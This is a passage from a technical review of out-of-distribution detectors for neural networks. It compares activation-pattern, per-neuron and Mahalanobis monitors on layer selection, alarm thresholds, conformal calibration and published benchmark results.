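| CIFAR-10 with altered contrast | 27 | 8 | 32 | 4 |
| Unaltered CIFAR-10 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 2 |

The monitor worked better on pre-activations than on activations after ReLU, in both layers and on all eleven kinds of input tested. Its thresholds allowed alarms on 10% of correctly classified ID images, and after ReLU it did worse than random alarms at that rate.

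The spike at zero, described earlier, may explain this. If a neuron's pre-activations for a class have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a new image with a pre-activation of −4 lies five standard deviations below the mean. But ReLU turns the −4 into a zero, which is inside the interval for the neuron's activations. An image that barely activates the layer can therefore receive a vote from every such neuron and look more typical than a real ID image.

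However, ReLU may not be the only cause of the gap in the table. Without clusters, activations from the second-to-last hidden layer did at least as well as pre-activations from the last one on all eleven kinds of input. On images with altered contrast, the activations caught 20% of the errors and the pre-activations caught 12%. Dividing the activations into two clusters per class cut their rate to 8%. Clustering helped before ReLU but hurt after it, so the gap is partly a result of clustering.

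*On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) reports the opposite for the Mahalanobis detector, whose AUROC was generally higher after ReLU than just before it. The features were averages over whole channels, which probably explains the difference. An average over many positions is seldom exactly zero, so the spike at zero largely disappears. Averaging before ReLU can also hide a strong response. A channel with the values 3, −1, −1 and −1 has an average of 0, the same as a channel of four zeros, but applying ReLU first gives averages of 0.75 and 0.

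Binary patterns mostly don't depend on whether activations are read before or after ReLU. A neuron is on after ReLU exactly when its pre-activation was positive, so its bit is the same in both cases. The NAP detector's ranks are also the same if it pools by the largest value and enough channels are positive, because ReLU preserves the order of positive values. With average pooling, the ranks can change.

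### Mahalanobis detectors at different depths

Anthony and Kamnitsas pasted artificial objects onto chest X-rays and measured the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in networks that classify such images. Grey squares were easier to detect in earlier layers, and the AUROC for white rings peaked at a different depth than for squares. Tuning the layer weights for one shape made detection of the other worse.

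They then used real differences. In one test, the networks had trained on scans without medical devices and the OOD scans showed pacemakers. In the other, the networks had trained on men and the OOD scans were of women. These are the AUROCs:

| OOD scans and network | Last hidden layer | Best layer, chosen with hindsight | Sum over layers | Sum without the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
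| Pacemakers, ResNet-18 | 0.571 | 0.751 | 0.645 | 0.714 |
| Pacemakers, VGG-16 | 0.558 | 0.764 | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Women, ResNet-18 | 0.556 | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.703 |
| Women, VGG-16 | 0.552 | 0.763 | 0.630 | 0.667 |

The last hidden layer was little better than chance in all four cases, and leaving it out improved every sum. It may not have represented pacemakers, perhaps because the networks had learned to recognise fluid around the lungs and pacemakers are irrelevant to that task. The best layers weren't early ones, however. In the ResNet, pacemakers were easiest to detect in the deepest of the network's four parts. These results therefore count only against the last layer, not against late layers in general.

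Anthony and Kamnitsas proposed one detector for each of the four parts. Each detector standardizes the distances in its part using the training mean and standard deviation, so that no layer dominates, and then adds them up. A scan is flagged as OOD if any detector raises an alarm. When the OOD scans included both pacemakers and women, this gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on ID and OOD images) of 71.4%, against 68.1% for a single weighted sum. They chose the four alarm thresholds by a search that used the OOD scans, so 71.4% is the best this design could achieve on those scans rather than an estimate of its accuracy in practice.

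### Learning a weight for each layer

The weighted sum comes from Lee and colleagues, who noticed in 2018 that early features often separated OOD images better than the final ones. They combine the layers by logistic regression, which amounts to

P(OOD) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ αₗdₗ)))

Here dₗ is the squared Mahalanobis distance in layer l. The engineer calculates the distances for a set of validation images, labels each image as ID or OOD, and fits b and the weights αₗ so that the formula gives high probabilities for OOD images and low ones for ID images. A layer whose distances don't help gets a weight near zero. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN, this step alone raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.984 and cut FPR95 from 45.5% to 8.6%.

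The regression needs examples of OOD inputs, and its weights are fitted to those examples. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) objected that Lee and colleagues had in effect trained a separate detector for every OOD dataset.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, measured how much layer weights vary between datasets. Regression assigned larger weights to early layers for some medical images, to middle layers for others and to late layers for ImageNet. Within ImageNet, the weights also differed between two near-OOD validation sets.

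As an alternative, they built PRISM, which joins the layers before fitting any Gaussian. It averages each channel, rescales each layer's vector to length 1 and places the vectors end to end. It then keeps 512 principal components and multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within them by the squared length of whatever the components leave out. PRISM needs only ID data. The table compares its AUROC with those of two Mahalanobis detectors:

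| ID data | Penultimate layer | Weighted layers | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.898 | 0.544 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.887 | 0.918 | 0.945 |
| Tissue samples | 0.781 | 0.969 | 0.920 |
| Endoscopy | 0.737 | 0.985 | 0.926 |
| Brain scans | 0.987 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Learned weights gave the best results on tissue and endoscopy images but were close to chance on ImageNet. They can be useful if the engineer knows what kind of OOD input to expect. Results for the weighted detector vary widely even on a single benchmark. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, Krumpl and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.848, while Guglielmo and Masana report 0.613.

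*TrustMix* (2026) takes an unweighted average of the Mahalanobis distances from several blocks of a network and reports that, in deeper networks, this gives a better OOD signal than the last layer alone. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, also recommends using several layers, as far as the system's resources allow, to avoid searching for the best one.

Using more layers doesn't always make a detector accurate. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared single-layer and multi-layer Mahalanobis detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-100. The extra layers raised the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.864 on a convolutional network and from 0.356 to 0.884 on a small transformer, but only from 0.411 to 0.455 on another transformer. When they corrupted both the ID and OOD images, so that the detector had to recognise new classes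 through noise or blur, the multi-layer detector's AUROC on the convolutional network fell to 0.610.

In the same study, a different score showed that Gaussian noise made ID and OOD images harder to separate in late layers, while defocus blur did so in early ones. An early layer may therefore be good for detecting blur but bad for detecting a new object in a blurred image.

### Selecting layers for binary patterns

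The NAP detector tunes every layer on validation images and keeps the best few. To rank the layers, Olber and colleagues measured how accurately each one alone separated ID from OOD validation images. They tried keeping 3, 5, 7 and 9 layers, with both the sum and the majority vote.

The layers that separate two datasets well can be almost anywhere in a network. In the supplementary examples, layer 1 of a ResNet distinguished CIFAR-10 from pictures of clothing with 90% accuracy, while layer 12 of a VGG network distinguished STL-10, another set of photographs, from CIFAR-100 with 98% accuracy. Accuracy varied strongly between layers. The search is useful because settings that did well on the validation data also tended to do well on other OOD datasets.

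The table shows the average accuracy on OOD datasets that played no part in the search:

| Layers kept | VGG-16, sum | VGG-16, vote | ResNet-50, sum | ResNet-50, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.4% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 80.9% | 79.0% | 77.5% |
| 7 | 82.0% | 82.4% | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| 9 | 82.2% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 77.5% |

Extra layers helped VGG-16, especially with voting, but did not help ResNet-50. This may be partly because the search evaluates each layer separately. The top nine can therefore include neighbouring layers that make the same mistakes, and voting among those layers is no better than using one of them.

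If an OOD image looks strange in only two of nine layers, the majority vote accepts it, while the any-layer rule of the per-neuron monitor raises an alarm. But if each of the nine layers independently gave false alarms on 5% of ID images, the any-layer rule would flag 37% of them and the majority vote almost none. Real layers are not independent, so the actual gap would be smaller. Since corruptions and new classes tend to appear at different depths, a majority vote over the whole network seems a poor choice for catching both.

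Searching for the best layer requires examples of OOD inputs. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024), which tests an activation-based detector on satellite images, chose the best layer for each experiment where it had such examples. It had none for its largest dataset, so it used a middle layer because middle layers had often done well elsewhere.

### Whether late layers are still a good default

Abdelzad and colleagues made the strongest case against late layers in 2019. A late layer separates CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters, and a detector has to distinguish OOD images from all ten. In an earlier layer, the ID images form a single group that is easier to enclose. Using a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data, they found that the same fairly early layer of a ResNet worked best for all four OOD datasets they tried. However, all four came from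 other image collections, and at least one, SVHN, differs from CIFAR-10 in its low-level statistics, so the result may not hold for new classes photographed in the same way as the training classes.

Evidence from ImageNet favors later layers. *Catalyst* (2026), which computes a score from a layer's activation statistics, found that ID and OOD images overlapped heavily in the first three stages of a ResNet-50 and separated better only in the fourth. Müller and Hein count Mahalanobis detectors that use the features just before the output among the most effective methods at this scale. Using earlier layers barely improved PRISM's results on ImageNet, and on one near-OOD set its AUROC was 0.688, compared with 0.755 for a Mahalanobis variant that uses only the penultimate layer.

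PRISM's results on CIFAR-100 help to reconcile the two. Compared with Müller and Hein's length-normalised detector on the penultimate layer, PRISM raised the AUROC from 0.824 to 0.924 on handwritten digits and from 0.871 to 0.932 on textures, which are both far-OOD. On CIFAR-10 images, which are near-OOD, the AUROC fell from 0.717 to 0.706. PRISM differs from that detector in more than its choice of layers, but the pattern fits the other studies. Late layers remain a reasonable default for detecting new classes of natural photographs, but a poor one for corruptions, unusual image styles and medical artefacts.

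A layer's score also depends on the model fitted to it. In the clothing test by Ahuja and colleagues, the second-to-last layer scored much worse than the last layer when the Gaussians shared a covariance, and slightly better when they had separate ones. A layer that is bad for one detector may therefore suit another, and the best layer for binary patterns may differ from the best layer for Gaussians.

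None of these studies tests both families of detector at different depths of the same network. Olber and colleagues searched over layers for the NAP detector but ran the Mahalanobis detector with its published settings, and Krumpl and colleagues cite the NAP detector without testing it. The experiment would take little compute, because both detectors can use the same recorded activations.

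## Choice of thresholds

After choosing the layers, the engineer has to set several thresholds. Some change the score, and others determine which scores raise an alarm.

| Detector | Setting that changes the score | Setting that decides the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 binary monitor | Binarisation threshold, fixed at zero | Largest accepted Hamming distance, γ |
| NAP detector | Binarisation percentile, p, in each layer | Largest accepted Hamming distance, τ, in each layer |
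| Per-neuron Gaussian monitor | Interval width, k | Smallest accepted number of votes |
| Mahalanobis detector | None in the basic version | Largest accepted distance |

The basic Mahalanobis detector therefore has one number to set, while a NAP detector with nine layers has at least eighteen.

AUROC measures only ranking, so it cannot show whether an alarm threshold is badly chosen. Suppose ID images have Hamming distances of 2 to 5 and OOD images have distances of 8 to 12. The AUROC is 1 whether the alarm threshold is 6, which separates the two groups perfectly, or 15, which never raises an alarm.

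A bad binarisation threshold lowers the AUROC because the detector binarises the activations before it computes distances. If the bits no longer differ between ID and OOD images, the distances overlap and the ranking gets worse. A bad interval width k can similarly make the votes for ID and OOD images overlap.

Some detectors have no AUROC. Azeem and colleagues left the box monitor out of their AUROC comparison because it has no single threshold to vary. The voting version of the NAP detector also has no AUROC because it outputs only a yes or a no.

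### The Hamming threshold in the 2018 monitor

Cheng and colleagues tested three values of γ on the digit classifier, which misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The first two columns of results below are theirs, and the other two are calculated from them.

| γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors caught | False alarms per 10,000 images |
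|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 684 |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 157 |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 41 |

For γ = 0, the share of errors caught is 0.0766 × 0.1070 / 0.0119 = 0.69. A false alarm here means an alarm on a correctly classified image.

Cheng and colleagues recommend increasing γ on a validation set until an alarm is likely to coincide with a misclassification. This rule favours large values because alarms become more reliable as γ grows, but the monitor also misses more errors. Reducing γ from 2 to 1 catches 25 more errors per 10,000 images and adds 116 false alarms, or fewer than five for each extra error caught. Reducing it from 1 to 0 catches another 38 errors but adds 527 false alarms, or about 14 for each. Whether the additional false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of an alarm, which the share of justified alarms does not measure.

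The traffic-sign monitor flagged 32.92% of images with γ = 0, 15.0% with γ = 1, 7.08% with γ = 2 and 4.58% with γ = 3. The same calculation does not work here. It would imply that the monitor caught 102% of the errors with γ = 0, because the network's error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 kinds of sign and the monitor covers only stop signs. However, the percentages exactly fit a set of 240 images, with these counts:

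| γ | Alarms | Alarms on misclassified images | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

If these counts are right, raising γ from 0 to 3 removed 66 false alarms and missed only two more errors, a much better trade-off than on the digits. But these counts include at most eight errors, so one or two different images could have changed the result considerably.

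The digit and traffic-sign results concern errors on familiar data, not OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues found that testing monitors on OOD inputs does not identify the one that detects errors best, and there is no reason to expect a γ chosen for detecting errors to be best for detecting OOD inputs.

### Whole-number scores

The alarm rate on the digits changes sharply between γ = 0 and γ = 1 because the scores are whole numbers. About 5.65% of the validation images had patterns exactly one bit away from a recorded one, and the monitor must flag either all of them or none. An engineer who can tolerate alarms on at most 5% of images has to use γ = 1, which flags 2%.

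Two patterns with 51 ones each can differ only in an even number of bits, from 0 to 102, so the NAP detector has 52 possible scores rather than 103. Summing scaled distances from layers of different sizes produces many more possible values, so the summed version of the detector allows finer control of the threshold.

Vote counts have the same problem. If the activations in the layer of 84 neurons are assumed to be independent and Gaussian, a monitor that requires 77 votes to accept an image flags 3.7% of ordinary images, and one that requires 78 flags 8.8%, so no number of votes gives 5%. Mahalanobis distances are continuous, so with 1,000 held-out images the engineer can adjust the measured false-alarm rate in steps of 0.1%.

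Jumps like these may have distorted the clustering results described earlier. A standard remedy is to flag a random share of the tied inputs. In the example, flagging every image with fewer than 77 votes and a random quarter of those with exactly 77 gives a rate of 5%. This is fair in an experiment but awkward in a safety system, because the same image could raise an alarm one time and not the next. Breaking ties with a second score, such as the sum of the squared deviations, avoids this problem.

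### The binarisation percentile

An alarm threshold can be too strict or too lenient, but a binarisation threshold can be right for one kind of OOD input and wrong for another. Olber and colleagues found a clear example in the fifth layer of a VGG-16 network trained on pictures of clothing. The table shows how accurately Hamming distances in this layer separated clothing from two kinds of OOD image:

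| Binarisation percentile | Handwritten digits | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 83% | 67% |
| 90 | 64% | 79% |

Raising the percentile from 30 to 90 made the detector much worse on digits and much better on noise. A badly placed alarm threshold probably does not explain this, because the method fits that threshold to validation data, which here included both the digits and the noise. Olber and colleagues cite this reversal as one of the main reasons the method's settings need so much attention.

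A likely explanation is that the patterns at the two percentiles record different information about an image. With p = 30, the zeros mark the weakest 30% of channels, so the pattern mainly records which features are missing. With p = 90, the ones mark the strongest 10%, so it records which features dominate. Digits may lack features that clothing normally has, while noise may strongly activate channels that clothing does not. Olber and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, storing a pattern for each percentile should help with both kinds of input, much like the two-bit codes described earlier.

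The width k can cause a similar reversal in the per-neuron monitor. Suppose that all 84 neurons deviate from their means by 1.5 standard deviations for one OOD image, while for another, ten neurons deviate by 5 and the rest behave normally. The table gives the expected number of missing votes, under the same assumptions as before:

| k | Ordinary image | All neurons deviate by 1.5 | Ten neurons deviate by 5 |
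|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 84 | 33.5 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 10.2 |

With k = 1, the first OOD image is easy to detect, but the second is hard to distinguish from an ordinary image, whose count typically varies by about four votes. With k = 2 or 3, the second is easy to detect and the first gets every vote. Hashemi and colleagues used k = 2 throughout their 2021 experiments and did not report results for other widths. The Mahalanobis detector does not require choosing a width, because both kinds of deviation raise its score.

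### Setting the alarm threshold from ID images

The simplest way to set an alarm threshold is to compute the scores of some ID images and choose the value that accepts a given share of them, often 95%. Hashemi and colleagues did this in their 2021 comparison with the box monitor.

The engineer should set the threshold using ID images that were not used to build the detector. This matters most for stored patterns. A training image is at distance zero from its own entry on the list, so a threshold based on training scores would be zero. The formula that Olber and colleagues use to set τ corrects this by leaving out each image's own entry. For the Mahalanobis detector, training images give a threshold that is too low because they lie closer to the fitted model than new images do.

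Hashemi and colleagues used the same quantile for every layer when their monitor covered several. They note that using a separate quantile for each layer improves performance but risks overfitting.

Setting the threshold at a quantile of the ID scores controls only the false-alarm rate. The detector may still miss nearly every OOD input, and the engineer cannot tell this from ID images alone.

### Setting it from examples of OOD images

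With sample OOD images, the engineer can place the threshold between their scores and those of ID images. The NAP detector does this in each layer by searching for the τ that splits the Hamming distances into two groups with the least variation within each. *Monitizer* lets the user choose a kind of OOD input and a minimum accuracy on ID images. It could, for example, search for the settings that detect as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ID images. Hashemi and colleagues suggest using substitutes, such as noisy or adversarial images, when no real OOD images are available.

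A threshold chosen using sample OOD images may fail if future OOD inputs have different scores. Suppose that nearly all ID images have Hamming distances below 20 and the sample OOD images have distances around 80. A threshold of 50 separates them perfectly. If a new kind of object has distances around 35, the system misses every one, although the AUROC for these objects is close to 1. A threshold at the 95% quantile of the ID distances would have caught them.

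Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test that exposes this kind of failure. It uses three datasets:

1. Fit the detector to training images from a source dataset, such as pictures of clothing.
2. Choose the threshold that best separates other clothing images from a validation dataset, such as handwritten digits.
3. Measure the accuracy on fresh clothing images and a target dataset that played no part in the previous steps, such as random noise.

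They repeat this for every suitable combination of datasets and average the results. ID and OOD images count equally, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

To show that two datasets are not enough, Shafaei and colleagues trained a network directly to distinguish the source images from the validation images. The network was almost always right on new images from the same two datasets, averaged over 46 pairs. Its accuracy fell to 68% on target datasets, averaged over 308 combinations of source, validation and target datasets. The differences it had learned between the source and validation images were of limited use for recognising other unfamiliar images. In general, the detectors with the most freedom to adapt to the validation data lost the most accuracy on target datasets.

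A single alarm threshold leaves little to tune, but the NAP detector also requires choosing the layers, the pooling and the percentiles. In the example above, a search that used digits as the validation data would select p = 30 for the fifth layer, which is the worse setting for noise. Olber and colleagues therefore used the three-dataset test when they compared 308 combinations.

They also tried preferring low values of τ when choosing the type of pooling, because they expected a low threshold to tolerate a change in the OOD data better than a high one. Compared with choosing the pooling by validation accuracy, this raised the average accuracy in three of four set-ups when they kept three or five layers, and lowered it in all four when they kept seven or nine. The differences were all below 2.5 percentage points, so the idea has only weak support.

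### Whether sample OOD images help

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this question. It compared 24 monitors, built by applying four scoring methods, including the Mahalanobis detector and the box monitor, to two networks for each of three datasets. The tests used nine kinds of unfamiliar input, three each of new classes, altered images and adversarial images. The monitors had to reject misclassified inputs, whether ID or OOD. The study did not include a detector based on binary patterns.

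The threshold for each kind of input was chosen in four ways: using in-distribution (ID) images alone, ID images with examples of that kind, ID images with examples of the other eight kinds, and all of these together. ID images alone are enough because the network misclassifies some of them, so there are errors for the monitor to reject.

As expected, thresholds were best when chosen with examples of the kind of input in the test. Without such examples, adding examples of the other eight kinds to the ID images did not help. Dang and colleagues recommend using ID images alone in that case, since this gave better results on one overall measure and made no significant difference on another. Adding the other kinds also made the threshold worse when the right examples were available, because it diluted them.

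The measure used to choose the threshold also matters. Their first choice was a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here recall is the share of errors caught, and precision is the share of alarms raised on actual errors. If 80% of the tuning images are errors, a monitor that rejects every image has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, which is hard to exceed. In 116 of 864 experiments, the threshold chosen using F1 rejected every test image. Dang and colleagues then balanced the tuning data, and also replaced F1 with the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct answers accepted. This mean is zero for a monitor that rejects everything, because it accepts no correct answers.

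Thresholds chosen by the geometric mean did better than the usual 95% rule on both overall measures, but the 95% rule gave fewer false alarms, as it is designed to do.

### Conformal calibration

A 95% quantile measured on a few images is only an estimate. Conformal calibration turns it into a guarantee about false alarms. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the standard recipe, which applies to any score. The engineer computes the scores of N held-out ID images, sorts them from lowest to highest, and sets the alarm threshold to the score at position

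⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 100 and α = 0.05, the position is 96. A new ID image is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, apart from ties, and only the top five places lie above the threshold. The probability of a false alarm is therefore 5/101, or 4.95%. With fewer than 19 images, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so no threshold can guarantee 5%.

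Another way to apply the rule is to give each new input a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (N + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p is at most α. Ties between whole-number scores increase p, so the guarantee still holds, but the false-alarm rate is usually below α.

Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues used this approach in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (2022) to replace the manually chosen vote count of their per-neuron monitor. They scored each input by the share of neurons whose activations fell outside their intervals, and calibrated the score on 100 street scenes. But their p-value formula omits the 1 that should be added to both the numerator and the denominator. An alarm at p ≤ 0.05 therefore covers the top six of 101 ranks instead of the top five, so the false-alarm probability can reach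 5.9%.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an engineer with only one set may get a false-alarm rate above or below the chosen one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) demonstrated this variation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* with 53 calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each. The false-alarm rate varied around the chosen 10%, closely following the beta distribution that theory predicts. For sets this large, the standard deviation is only about 0.3 percentage points. With 100 images and α = 0.05, the same theory gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and about one calibration set in eleven leads to a false-alarm rate above 8%.

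*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses a threshold strict enough to keep the false-alarm rate below α with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the detector may raise an alarm only if at most one of 100 calibration scores is as high as the new image's score. With 1,000 calibration images the limit is 40, so the average false-alarm rate rises from 2.0% to 4.1%, closer to the 5% allowed. More calibration images therefore let the detector catch more out-of-distribution images with the same guarantee.

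Novello and colleagues applied a similar correction to published AUROCs, so that, with 99% confidence, the corrected values are not based on underestimated false-alarm rates. The correction lowered the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 from 0.867 to 0.855 for near-OOD images and from 0.902 to 0.891 for far-OOD images.

### What the guarantee assumes

The main assumption is that the calibration images and future ID images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This holds for independent images from the same source, but fails if the calibration images were also used to fit the detector or if later images come from a new camera or season. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three possible reasons for an alarm: an OOD input, a rare but familiar input, or data that violate exchangeability.

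Cheng and colleagues argued in 2018 that real driving data will probably differ from the test data, but they also chose γ on a validation set that they expected to match real use. If it does not match, their monitor's guarantee about recorded patterns still holds, but its false-alarm rate is as uncertain as that of any other detector. If it does match, an engineer can also bound the false-alarm rate by calibrating the Hamming distance conformally.

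Thresholds are also harder to choose for video, because it has many frames and consecutive frames are similar. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame means 1.5 false alarms a second on average. Some robot monitors therefore calibrate over whole runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits the probability of any false alarm during a successful run, if new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) similarly calibrates on the largest deviation in each run, but treats its error rate as approximate because it omits the small-sample correction.

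Combining detectors can also break the guarantee. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) calibrates three detectors at 5% each and accepts an input only if all three do. The guarantee holds for each detector but not for the combination, which could flag up to 15% of ID inputs. The same limit of 15% applies to a monitor that raises an alarm if any of three layers does, when each layer is calibrated at 5%. To keep the overall rate within 5%, the engineer can calibrate each layer at 1.67%, or combine the layers' scores into one and calibrate that.

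Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee does not ensure that a detector will catch OOD inputs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the guarantee hardly depends on which score the detector uses. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it while flagging about 5% of both ID and OOD inputs. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) adds that controlling false alarms often reduces the ability to detect OOD inputs.

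Conformal methods can limit missed detections instead, if the engineer has examples of what the system must detect. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this for cameras, using images of fire and smoke. An OOD detector would need calibration images exchangeable with the unfamiliar inputs it will receive, but the engineer usually does not know what those inputs will be.

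## Direct comparisons on image classifiers and object detectors

Olber and colleagues presented the main direct comparison of the two families in 2023, together with the NAP detector. They ran the NAP detector, the Mahalanobis detector and many others on the same networks and images. The NAP detector had the better averages, but its lead was small and depended on the training data and the choice of settings.

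### The 308 trials

Olber and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They used the three-dataset test described earlier, setting the alarm threshold on one OOD dataset and measuring accuracy on another. They list seven datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), letters (NotMNIST) and four collections of photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and TinyImageNet).

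Seven datasets allow only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 trials, not 308, because each trial uses three different datasets in three roles. Their slides list two more datasets, both made of random noise. Six of the nine served as training data. For four of these six, the remaining eight datasets give 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs of validation and target datasets. The other two, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, share most of their classes, so neither can sensibly serve as OOD data for the other, which leaves 7 × 6 = 42 pairs for each. This gives 4 × 56 + 2 × 42 = 308 trials, and weighting the results by these counts reproduces the published averages.

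Most of these trials use far-OOD inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, only two of the seven possible target datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, contain similar photographs. The other five contain digits, letters, clothing or noise.

The table gives the best average result of the NAP detector on each measure:

| Measure | Network | NAP detector | Mahalanobis detector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
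| AUROC | VGG-16 | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.030 |
| AUROC | ResNet-50 | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.011 |
| Accuracy | VGG-16 | 0.833 | 0.823 | 0.010 |
| Accuracy | ResNet-50 | 0.798 | 0.789 | 0.009 |

Olber and colleagues describe the first difference as 3.4%, a relative increase, and conclude that their method performs better by a considerable margin. On ResNet-50, however, the NAP detector's AUROC was 0.8567, while that of its closest rival, ODIN, was 0.8561. ODIN, a 2017 method by Liang, Li and Srikant, softens the network's confidence and slightly alters the input.

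On VGG-16, neither version of the NAP detector beat the Mahalanobis detector on both accuracy and AUROC. One version adds up the distances from nine layers. It had an AUROC of 0.914 and an accuracy of 0.8223, just below the Mahalanobis detector's accuracy of 0.8229. The other version had an accuracy of 0.833, but it takes a majority vote and therefore has no AUROC.

### Results by training dataset

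These are the AUROCs for each training dataset:

| Training dataset | VGG-16, NAP | VGG-16, Mahalanobis | ResNet-50, NAP | ResNet-50, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.836 | 0.887 | 0.836 | 0.849 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.682 | 0.661 | 0.654 |
| STL-10 | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.805 | 0.758 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.929 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.818 |

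On VGG-16, the NAP detector's overall lead is due to its results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. With the other four training datasets, the Mahalanobis detector was ahead by 0.003. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have 100 and 200 classes, while the others have ten, and the Mahalanobis detector's single shared covariance may fit many classes badly. But on ResNet-50 the NAP detector's lead on these two datasets shrank to 0.008 and 0.015, so the number of classes cannot fully explain the gap.

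CIFAR-10 is the only training dataset on which the Mahalanobis detector scored higher than the binary activation pattern detector with both networks. Neither did especially well there, while ODIN scored 0.915 on VGG-16 and 0.923 on ResNet-50.

The accuracies give a different picture:

| Training dataset | VGG-16, NAP | VGG-16, Mahalanobis | ResNet-50, NAP | ResNet-50, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
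| MNIST | 0.990 | 0.939 | 0.988 | 0.938 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.940 | 0.921 | 0.942 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.597 | 0.647 |
| STL-10 | 0.795 | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.749 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.817 | 0.743 | 0.742 | 0.700 |

MNIST accounts for almost the entire lead in accuracy. Over the 252 trials with other training datasets, the average accuracies of the two detectors differ by less than 0.001 on both networks.

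The MNIST result is probably due more to the alarm threshold than to the score. On VGG-16, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.9999, so some threshold would have separated the digits from the OOD images almost perfectly. The thresholds chosen on the validation datasets evidently did not suit the target datasets. A threshold set to accept 95% of ID images would have given an accuracy of about (0.95 + 1)/2 = 0.975, compared with the 0.939 in the table.

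The number of trials also makes the averages look more certain than they are. All the trials with one training dataset and one type of network test the same trained classifier, so there are only six classifiers of each type. Across the six VGG-16 classifiers, the NAP detector's average lead in AUROC is 0.027, with a standard error of 0.023, so different training datasets could easily have reversed the lead.

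Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski tested OOD detectors on three variations of the ResNet-101 and ResNet-110 designs and found that the best detector depended on the details of the architecture. Olber and colleagues likewise caution that the NAP detector's performance depends closely on the architecture and on how well the classifier is trained.

Some of the other baselines may not have worked properly. OpenMax, an older method for rejecting unknown classes, had an AUROC and an accuracy of exactly 0.5000 with both FashionMNIST networks, as it would if it gave every image the same score. On the VGG-16 network trained on TinyImageNet, the energy score and two methods built on it, ReAct and ASH, had AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.500, although plain softmax confidence reached 0.670. These results weaken the broader claim that the NAP detector beats the state of the art, though they do not directly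 affect the Mahalanobis results.

### How the settings were chosen

Olber and colleagues tried 16 versions of the NAP detector on each network. The versions differed in the criterion for choosing the type of pooling (two options), the number of layers (four options) and the way of combining the layers (two options). They entered the best versions in the comparison, but they had measured all 16 on the same 308 trials that the comparison used.

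Choosing the best of 16 test results favours the NAP detector, because some of the differences between versions are due to chance. The Mahalanobis detector had only one entry, with its published settings. The table compares their accuracies:

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis detector | 82.29% | 78.92% |
| Best NAP version | 83.26% | 79.82% |
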